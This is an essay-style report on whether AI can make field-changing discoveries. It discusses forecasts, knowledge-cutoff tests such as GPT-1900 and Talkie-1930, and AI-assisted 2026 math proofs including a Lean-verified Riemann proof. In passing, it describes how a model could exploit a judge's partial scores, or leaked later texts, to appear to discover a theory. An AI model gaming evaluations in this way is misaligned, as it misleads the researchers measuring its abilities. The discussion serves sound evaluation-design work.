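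The first question may make less difference to the forecast than people assume. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years if present methods are enough. If it needs another idea as big as the transformer, Lindy's formula gives a chance of 5/14, or 36 percent, assuming companies could use the idea at once. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should forecast 48 percent. If she became certain that a breakthrough was necessary, her forecast would fall only to 36 percent.

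### How earlier forecasts fared

Optimists have made failed forecasts since the field began. In the late 1950s the *New York Times* described Rosenblatt's perceptron as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to Transformer. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year", according to Cheddar. Fortune (2024) notes that he had previously said 2029. No such system existed by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would take over 90 percent of coding by September, and the Effective Altruism Forum post says this hadn't happened even at his own company.

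The dates of other optimistic forecasts have not yet arrived. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying they are "pretty much on track". Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk's forecast for 2029, which is three years away.

Forecasts that expected slow progress have also failed badly. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement in November they still expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked how likely such an effort was to succeed within a 40-day window,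 answering 0.05 percent.

According to Aaronson (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have agreed twenty years ago that the time to panic about AI taking over the world was when it solved major mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the other Clay Millennium Problems. He now accuses skeptics of dismissing each achievement once it happens and naming another that they say would change their minds.

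Marcus's record is better than this complaint suggests. He predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and R&D World reported that its launch met considerable backlash. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus points to his 2024 forecast that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was amazing but didn't generalize to much else. His 2022 claim that scaling would not solve AI's core problems is harder to judge, because people disagree about which problems are core.

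The chess example also shows that abandoning a test can be reasonable. A machine beat the world champion without anything like general intelligence, so people learned that chess required less than they had thought. Skeptics are more convincing when they say beforehand what won't count, as Wolf did with proofs.

These optimists were mostly wrong about when broad abilities would arrive, while forecasters who expected slow progress underestimated how soon AI would manage a task whose result a machine could check. Neither record helps much in predicting when AI will produce field-changing ideas, and hardly anyone has offered a date for that. Hassabis has done so indirectly, because his definition of AGI includes such ideas. His latest forecast implies that a system capable of Einstein's kind of discovery will exist by the end of 2029.

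## Tests that withhold the discovery from the model

Researchers can use past discoveries to test current AI systems. In a knowledge-cutoff test, a developer trains a model only on texts from before a discovery and checks whether the model can make that discovery. The testers already know the answer, so they don't have to wait decades to find out whether an idea is right, as geologists did with continental drift.

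### The Einstein test

The best-known test of this kind is the Einstein test, which Hassabis proposed in New Delhi in February 2026. A developer would train a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he described success as a sign of true AGI. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that today's systems clearly could not pass, but El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects a system to do so within the next decade.

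The 1911 cutoff makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. Einstein had already written about the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article, so a complete collection of texts up to 1911 would contain it. A model could therefore pass the test without refuting Zahavy, who thinks a language model could not produce that idea. To test his claim, the texts would have to stop before 1907.

In May 2026 the journal Communications of the ACM published a more detailed protocol:

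1. The developer submits the system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough.
2. The committee collects everything known before that breakthrough. The system can train on this collection and consult it again during the test.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers supply any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment wasn't feasible then, the system can design another approach, and the testers have to see that someone carries it out.

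The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it, and fails if it gives up or persists with a wrong answer. The protocol doesn't set a time limit or specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

The fourth step answers the worry, raised by the cholera example, that a model can't get beyond the variables in its data. The third step is very hard to do fairly. For special relativity, the proposal suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this by 1905, and physicists first measured it in 1938. Time dilation is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to find, so naming it gives away part of the answer, even though the proposal itself warns testers against such hints.

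### GPT-1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is an early attempt at a test of this kind. Hla, who publishes his models under the name mhla, built a model called GPT-1900 using Karpathy's nanochat. It has 3.29 billion parameters. mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he trained one version:

- He pretrained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
- He continued pretraining on physics texts alone.
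- He trained it on examples of answers about physics.
- He used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that the physics of 1900 could not explain.

The observations in the last stage came from the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and each electron's energy depends on the light's color rather than its brightness. The model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics failed to explain this. Hla also built the training around a running average of how coherent the answers were, which suggests that getting a model of this size to write coherent physics was itself hard.

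This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he calls it an early milestone on the way to a better eleventh version. The score is hard to interpret because he doesn't give the scale or the model's score before this training. He also reports the score from the training step where it peaked, which makes the model look slightly better than it would at a step chosen beforehand.

The task is also easier than discovery. In Kuhn's terms, explaining why the old physics fails means recognizing an anomaly. Einstein's contribution in 1905 was to propose that light comes in separate units. A model could get credit for reasoning well about the anomaly without proposing anything like that.

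mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard 22-billion-token model was also trained on some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 seems to have started from that model. Hla built a separate line of models from only pre-1900 texts, and a score from one of those would be better evidence. He has also released a model with a later cutoff, which mhla's *GPT-1905* says was trained on about 40 billion tokens, including Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

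A more basic problem is that GPT-1900 is a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several historical models, including its own TypewriterLM, with two ordinary ones. The tests were two sets of school science questions and a task of picking the most sensible continuation of a passage. Most questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

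| Model | Texts up to | Easier science | Harder science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

These scores are for the models before any training in conversation or physics reasoning. Some questions may concern things nobody knew in 1900, which would be unfair to the older models. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions was unlikely to invent quantum theory, and its failure to do so is very weak evidence about language models in general.

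### Talkie-1930

Talkie-1930 is about four times as large as GPT-1900 and was trained on about twelve times as much text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The team's model page, *talkie-1930-13b-base* (talkie-lm), also gives 260 billion tokens. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* gives 2.6 trillion, which is ten times too high.

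The Einstein test won't work on Talkie, because general relativity and quantum mechanics had both been published by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying. So far they have published results only from easier tests.

In one of these tests, Levine and colleagues gave historical models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, Talkie changed one plus sign to a minus to produce the decoding program. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, although with 100 attempts a lucky edit is hard to rule out. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Models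 trained on the modern web did far better, but the historical models improved slowly and steadily as they got larger.

They also measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, was highest for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This shows that later events are unfamiliar to the model, but not whether it could have predicted any of them.

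When asked to describe 2026, Talkie predicted steamships that would take ten days between London and New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The answer suggests that a model trained on everything before 1930 doesn't think like a well-informed person of 1930, because much of its text is far older. A physicist in 1911 knew which ideas were out of date, but a model has to infer this from a collection in which outdated books may outnumber current ones.

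To find out how much training on old texts limited Talkie, its developers trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The second model did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half, and the two models performed similarly at understanding language and handling numbers.

Bad transcription probably explains part of the remaining gap. Optical character recognition (OCR) software has to turn images of old documents into text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70 percent.

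Current systems are much stronger than Talkie. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. So tests that withhold the discovery have to use weak models, because the strongest ones have already read about it.

### Later knowledge that gets in

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. One version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from a modern introduction to an old book, a footnote in a reprint or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to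 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". The most accurate scanning software uses modern AI models, which sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

Even a small leak may spoil a knowledge-cutoff test. A footnote in a reprint of Maxwell saying that Einstein later did away with the ether would give the model the idea it is meant to discover. The model might rarely repeat that idea after pretraining, but reinforcement learning could then make it do so often, and the leaked idea would look like the model's own discovery.

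Asking a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A model might never mention Einstein and still treat the ether as doubtful. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead presents known discoveries as puzzles with the specialist terms removed. This stops a model from matching keywords, but a model that has read about a discovery many times may still recognize it. If it solves the puzzle, testers can't easily tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

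### Hints from people who know the answer

Even a model trained on nothing that reveals the discovery gets its problem from someone who knows what the discovery was. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. But he says interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. A prompt that picks out the decisive observation turns the confusing situation into a well-defined problem.

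Physicists of the time also faced misleading observations. In 1903 René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and other French scientists reported seeing it before Robert Wood showed that it did not exist. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity. Einstein kept his theory, and later experiments supported it. A test that gives a model only the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactivity does not measure whether it can work out which evidence to distrust.

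Some of these prompts don't depend on hindsight, though. In a lecture in April 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over the physics of his day. One was Michelson and Morley's result, and the other was a problem with how heat energy is divided among the possible motions in matter. The first led to relativity, and the second was close to the problem that led to quantum theory. Testers could give a model Kelvin's words, along with other lists of open problems from the period. They shouldn't describe a man in a falling elevator, because on Zahavy's account that would supply the jump they are testing for.

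Judges can give away the answer too. Suppose a new theory amounts to 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to keep the ether. A model that gets only pass or fail has to search about a million combinations. If the judge instead reports how many choices are right, the model can change one at a time, see whether the score goes up, and find the theory in at most 21 attempts. Most of the information about the theory would then come from the judge.

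Talkie's training shows that a model can pick up a modern style from a judge's scores. Its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score how well its answers followed instructions, and the average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. Levine and colleagues accept that AI feedback inevitably brings in modern habits. If scores alone can teach a format, scores from a judge trained on modern physics might also teach a preference for modern physics.

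A judge can also be too strict. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors by the models. The rest involved problems such as flawed questions, wrong reference answers and graders who rejected correct answers. Checking a whole theory would be harder, because a model might express a correct theory in a form that no textbook uses. In 1926 Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's versions of quantum mechanics looked completely different, and it took further work to show that they were equivalent.

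### Too little text and computation

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, GPT-1900 took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and Talkie about 2 × 10²². OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, about fifteen times as many as Talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind current systems.

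The shortage is worse for science. Luo and colleagues' collection runs from 1700 to 1913 and contains 54 billion tokens. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 percent of it, although some of the books are also about science. The collection is in English, and Talkie's mostly is too. Einstein published in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita used French for their main account of the mathematics he needed, published in 1900. An English-only model would have to reinvent work that Einstein and Grossmann could look up.

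Extra computation can partly make up for missing text. TypewriterLM was trained on its collection about two and a half times over. A developer could also use reinforcement learning on old textbook problems, whose answers were known at the time.

### What a pass or a failure would show

A simple calculation shows how much each result should change someone's mind. Suppose that if the skeptics are right, a model can pass only through leaked text or hints, which happens with probability h. If their opponents are right, the model also has a probability c of making the discovery by itself. A pass then multiplies the odds in the opponents' favor by

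(c + (1 − c)h) / h

and a failure multiplies the odds in the skeptics' favor by 1 / (1 − c).

For a small model with imperfectly filtered texts, c might be 1 percent and h 5 percent. A pass would multiply the odds by only 1.2 and a failure by 1.01, so neither result would matter much. For a strong model with very clean texts, c might be 50 percent and h 0.1 percent. A pass would multiply the odds by about 500, but a failure would only double them.

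A success would therefore refute Zahavy's claim that a language model is structurally incapable of the jump, provided the texts stopped before 1907 and nobody supplied the equivalence principle. But it wouldn't show that the model could have chosen the problem, because the testers chose it. They also knew that a solution existed, while a scientist today could spend a career on a problem that nobody can solve yet.

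*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), by a theoretical physicist, points out that explaining a known result counts for less than predicting a new one. General relativity explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists still wanted it to predict something new. It predicted that the sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, and observations of the 1919 eclipse confirmed this.

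A knowledge-cutoff test can include real predictions, because the model's training data doesn't include what happened next. Testers could ask the model how far starlight bends near the sun. Einstein's 1911 paper gave half the correct amount, so a model that copied it would get this wrong, while one that had worked out general relativity could get it right. Testers could check the answer against the measured value without having to judge the theory.

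### A test that could separate the two sides

A model's failure to make a discovery is more informative when there is independent reason to think it was capable of succeeding. To find out, testers could ask the same model to make many discoveries that scientists made after its training cutoff, some ordinary and some field-changing, and then repeat the test with larger models. If larger models made more of the ordinary discoveries but none of the field-changing ones, that would support the skeptics. If they made more of both, scaling would look sufficient, even if field-changing discoveries remained much rarer. Because field-changing ideas are also harder to find, testers would have to include some ordinary problems that took scientists just as long to solve.

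Later cutoffs would allow much stronger models. Wolf suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they should not know about. Researchers have trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. According to Luo and colleagues, each used about 100 billion tokens per year of data, and the largest has 4 billion parameters. Testers could ask a model trained on texts up to 2016 to improve the translation programs of the time, and see whether it proposed something like the transformer. Running its proposals would take little computing power, because the original experiments needed little.

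Recent discoveries are also hard to use in these tests. A model's actual cutoff often differs from the one its developers intended, and scientists may not know for decades which recent ideas changed a field. A cutoff in the late 1950s, before Hess proposed that the sea floor spreads, might be a good compromise. Far more text exists from before then than from before 1911, and geologists have since accepted his idea. But Talkie's developers stopped at 1930 because American copyright still protects many later works, and anyone choosing a 1950s cutoff would probably need permission to use them.

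The test could also show which group of skeptics is right. The model would write down and rank 1,000 explanations for a puzzle before seeing any new experimental results. It would then request experiments and choose a final answer. Judges with later knowledge would score its work only after it had finished. If the right idea never appeared in the list, that would point to a lack of creativity. If it appeared but ranked 600th, the model would have lacked taste. If the model ranked it highly but then abandoned it despite experiments that supported it, the problem would be verification.

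Testers would also need to measure the effect of leaks. They could train a second copy of the model with a few modern footnotes added to its texts. If the second copy found the theory and the first did not, the footnotes would probably be the reason, and testers would know how few footnotes can spoil a result.

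## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about new ideas

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Nobody knew the answers, so the training data could not have contained them, and developers could use their strongest models. These results are therefore better evidence about today's AI than experiments with small models trained on old texts. But people had posed the problems, and software could check most of the solutions.

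### From May to October

As recently as January, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI was working at about the level of contest problems, as Alberto recounts in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). Four months later an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. The question is how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a well-chosen spacing gives roughly

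n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed above zero. OpenAI says it did this autonomously, during a routine evaluation.

In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that every map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches a small region, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to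 a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the result "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them.

The September result was more prestigious and much more contentious. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced that its agents had proved this can happen when an outside force pushes the fluid. The problem's official wording allows such a force if it is smooth. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel.

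On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted similar results for three related fluid equations. They had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year and made their breakthrough on August 15, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Rumors then reached OpenAI, and the two learned that a team there was using a similar approach on a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

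The dispute is mostly about credit, but it also bears on where the idea came from. Buckmaster attributes the basic strategy to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing fluids that break down under an outside force. If OpenAI's agents used the same strategy, people supplied the main strategy for both results.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. The most striking manuscript was about the Riemann hypothesis.

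### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann studied a function that adds up a power of every whole number:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

When s is greater than 1, this sum equals a product with one factor, 1 / (1 − p^−s), for each prime number p, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. He hypothesized that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

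These zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their average density. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula of Gauss's gives about 78,627, as noted in Datta (2026), *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 the formula's error is less than

√x × ln x / 8π

At a million, this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 129. At a trillion, it allows an error of about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion.

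In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6 percent. The result still allows infinitely many exceptions. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

OpenAI's October manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the real parts of the Riemann zeta function's zeros all stay at least some fixed distance below 1. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that these real parts are all less than 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros whose real parts came closer and closer to 1. Alpöge and Claude announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20.

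### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The public's knowledge of the division of labor comes from a four-page note by Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He posted it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, called the timing "horrible" and denied a cynical reading of it. He doesn't specify in the note which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

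By his account, Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians had already proved a similar hypothesis. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, he used a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov wanted to limit the number N of solutions to an equation. He built a polynomial that had every solution as a root, with each root repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so

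N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m

Stepanov used derivatives to show that the roots repeat, because a polynomial and its derivative are both zero at a repeated root. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so his proof doesn't carry over to them. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations known as theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested making the length the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

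It is hard to say how creative that suggestion was. Many proofs contain a number that the author has to set. Finding its value can be routine work at the end, or it can be what makes the whole argument possible. Alpöge, the only human witness, says Claude "far outpaced" him in the last stage, but he concedes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense", so he can't fully judge what Claude contributed.

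Choosing Stepanov's proof looks like an act of research taste, and on this account Alpöge made the choice. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which a person and a machine discover what neither could alone. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilled jockey on a fast horse. Neither description fits the May result if OpenAI is right that its model worked autonomously. How much people contributed seems to have varied a lot between the year's results, and the most famous one is not the best evidence of what a model can do alone.

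### What the checkers certified

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written. He said a version in ordinary language would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step in a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

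Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people meant, so earlier human work mattered a great deal. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The code proves Mathlib's statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by rewording it.

On November 21 the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they first converted the code to an inert form so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the checks. They then ran several checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a wrong proof.

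Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently compiled every file and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to assume the hypothesis somewhere in the code. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in about three.

A rival proof shows how much this kind of checking matters. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. McBurnett reports that Masullo's whole claim depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

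Alpöge's result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that this version is "vastly more important". Sutherland's checks also covered statements about the generalized hypothesis. On November 29 the company Axiom announced an extension to functions attached to other number systems. That proof assumes three published theorems, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to confirm that the code states those theorems correctly.

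The Clay Institute has not awarded its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement was of historic significance, but the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. So Alpöge can't receive the million dollars before late 2028.

At the end of November, the year's main results stood as follows:

| Date | Result | What people supplied | State of the checking |
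|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Counterexample on unit distances | The 1946 conjecture | Prominent mathematicians praised it |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | The 1939 conjecture | Algebra software can confirm it |
| September | Infinite fluid speed with an outside force | The problem and probably the strategy | A Lean proof exists |
| October 6 | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of others | The problems | Many have Lean proofs, and the rest may contain errors |
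| November 20 | Infinite fluid speed without an outside force | The problem, and two mathematicians working with AI | A numerical certificate was still missing in late November |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form | The problem and the approach | The Lean and Mathlib organizations certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| November 29 | Axiom's extension | The problem | The code assumes three published theorems |

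A 79-page paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster is missing a certificate. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on this certificate, so the claim is less secure than the Riemann proof, which appeared on the same day.

### Whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts

Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its proof to teach them something. In March the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics, or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before. Skeptics would treat these very differently, because a new type of mathematics sounds like transformational creativity, while a new connection could be combinational, like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

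Experts gave their first impressions of the November proof before anyone had read much of it. Keating said the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used completely different ingredients. He was comparing it with only one earlier proof, so the ingredients may not be new to mathematics. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the November proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

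Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of only 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, he found that the argument links the primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, all of which number theorists already study. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large.

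A small example shows why those two properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ × 3²⁰ is either zero or at least 3.6 × 10¹⁵, so if a separate calculation shows that it is less than 10¹⁵, it must be zero. Stepanov's argument works the same way, with repeated roots in place of divisibility and degree in place of size. Nineteenth-century proofs that e and π are transcendental, meaning that neither solves any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, also rely on a conflict between divisibility and size. The principle is therefore old, and anything new is probably in how the proof builds its objects.

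On this reading, the result looks more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics. That judgment is provisional because Rubinstein produced his longer, 265-page exposition by directing Claude, Codex and Gemini, and by the end of November no human had independently reviewed the long reconstructions in full.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how broad the proof is. Software sorted 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each Lean file to one of them. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the four other proofs he compared, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Twenty-nine percent of the links between its steps connected different fields. Zador isn't a mathematician and warns that the whole analysis was automatic. The count might also include fields used only in unnecessary steps, since Alpöge admits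 that the original code contains a lot of rubbish.

Zador thinks Claude's approach resembles Deep Blue's at chess, because every theorem already follows from the axioms and the hard part is searching for a path to it. But this description fits all of mathematics, including work that introduced new concepts. Évariste Galois introduced groups in the 1830s, and mathematicians can now define them and prove his theorems from the standard axioms. So the Riemann proof could contain new concepts even though it needs only those axioms. A useful new concept would appear as a definition in the proof's 76,000 lines of Lean code, which may contain thousands of definitions that nobody has assessed.

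Alpöge doesn't claim to have found the right concepts. McBurnett quotes him saying "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment", by which he means that a good definition would have made the proof easy. If mathematicians start using any of the proof's definitions in other work, that will be better evidence of their value than first impressions. Axiom's extension is an early sign that the method is useful beyond the original problem, although Axiom is a company that builds AI for mathematics.

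### Proof without understanding

Some mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands misses the purpose of mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the goal is to answer "why?", which this proof doesn't do at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by producing a quota of theorems.

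In July, before the fall's results, Tao argued that AI would turn mathematics' scarcity of proofs into an abundance. He wanted mathematicians to give less credit for generating proofs and for being first, and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing. He considers the last stage of digestion, finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao was harsher after the Riemann announcement, when he compared the work to strip-mining that takes all the fruit and leaves the landscape barren.

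Within ten days of the announcement, mathematicians had a much shorter proof, a 45-page outline and an extension to new cases, and AI had done much of the work on all three. This is some evidence against the harsher comment. But Tao has called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it explains trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. The expositions of the Riemann proof could have the same fault, and a reader who didn't already understand the proof would find it hard to notice.

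Whether understanding matters to the skeptics' argument depends on what they mean by changing a field. In Kuhn's sense, a field changes when its members adopt new concepts and standards, and they can't adopt concepts that nobody has extracted from the code. Boden's transformational creativity depends on the idea itself, so a proof could qualify before anyone understood it. A model that produced a transformational idea in 17 million lines of code would be creative in her sense, but the field would change only after someone else had extracted the idea and made it understandable.

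### Whether skeptics have moved the goalposts

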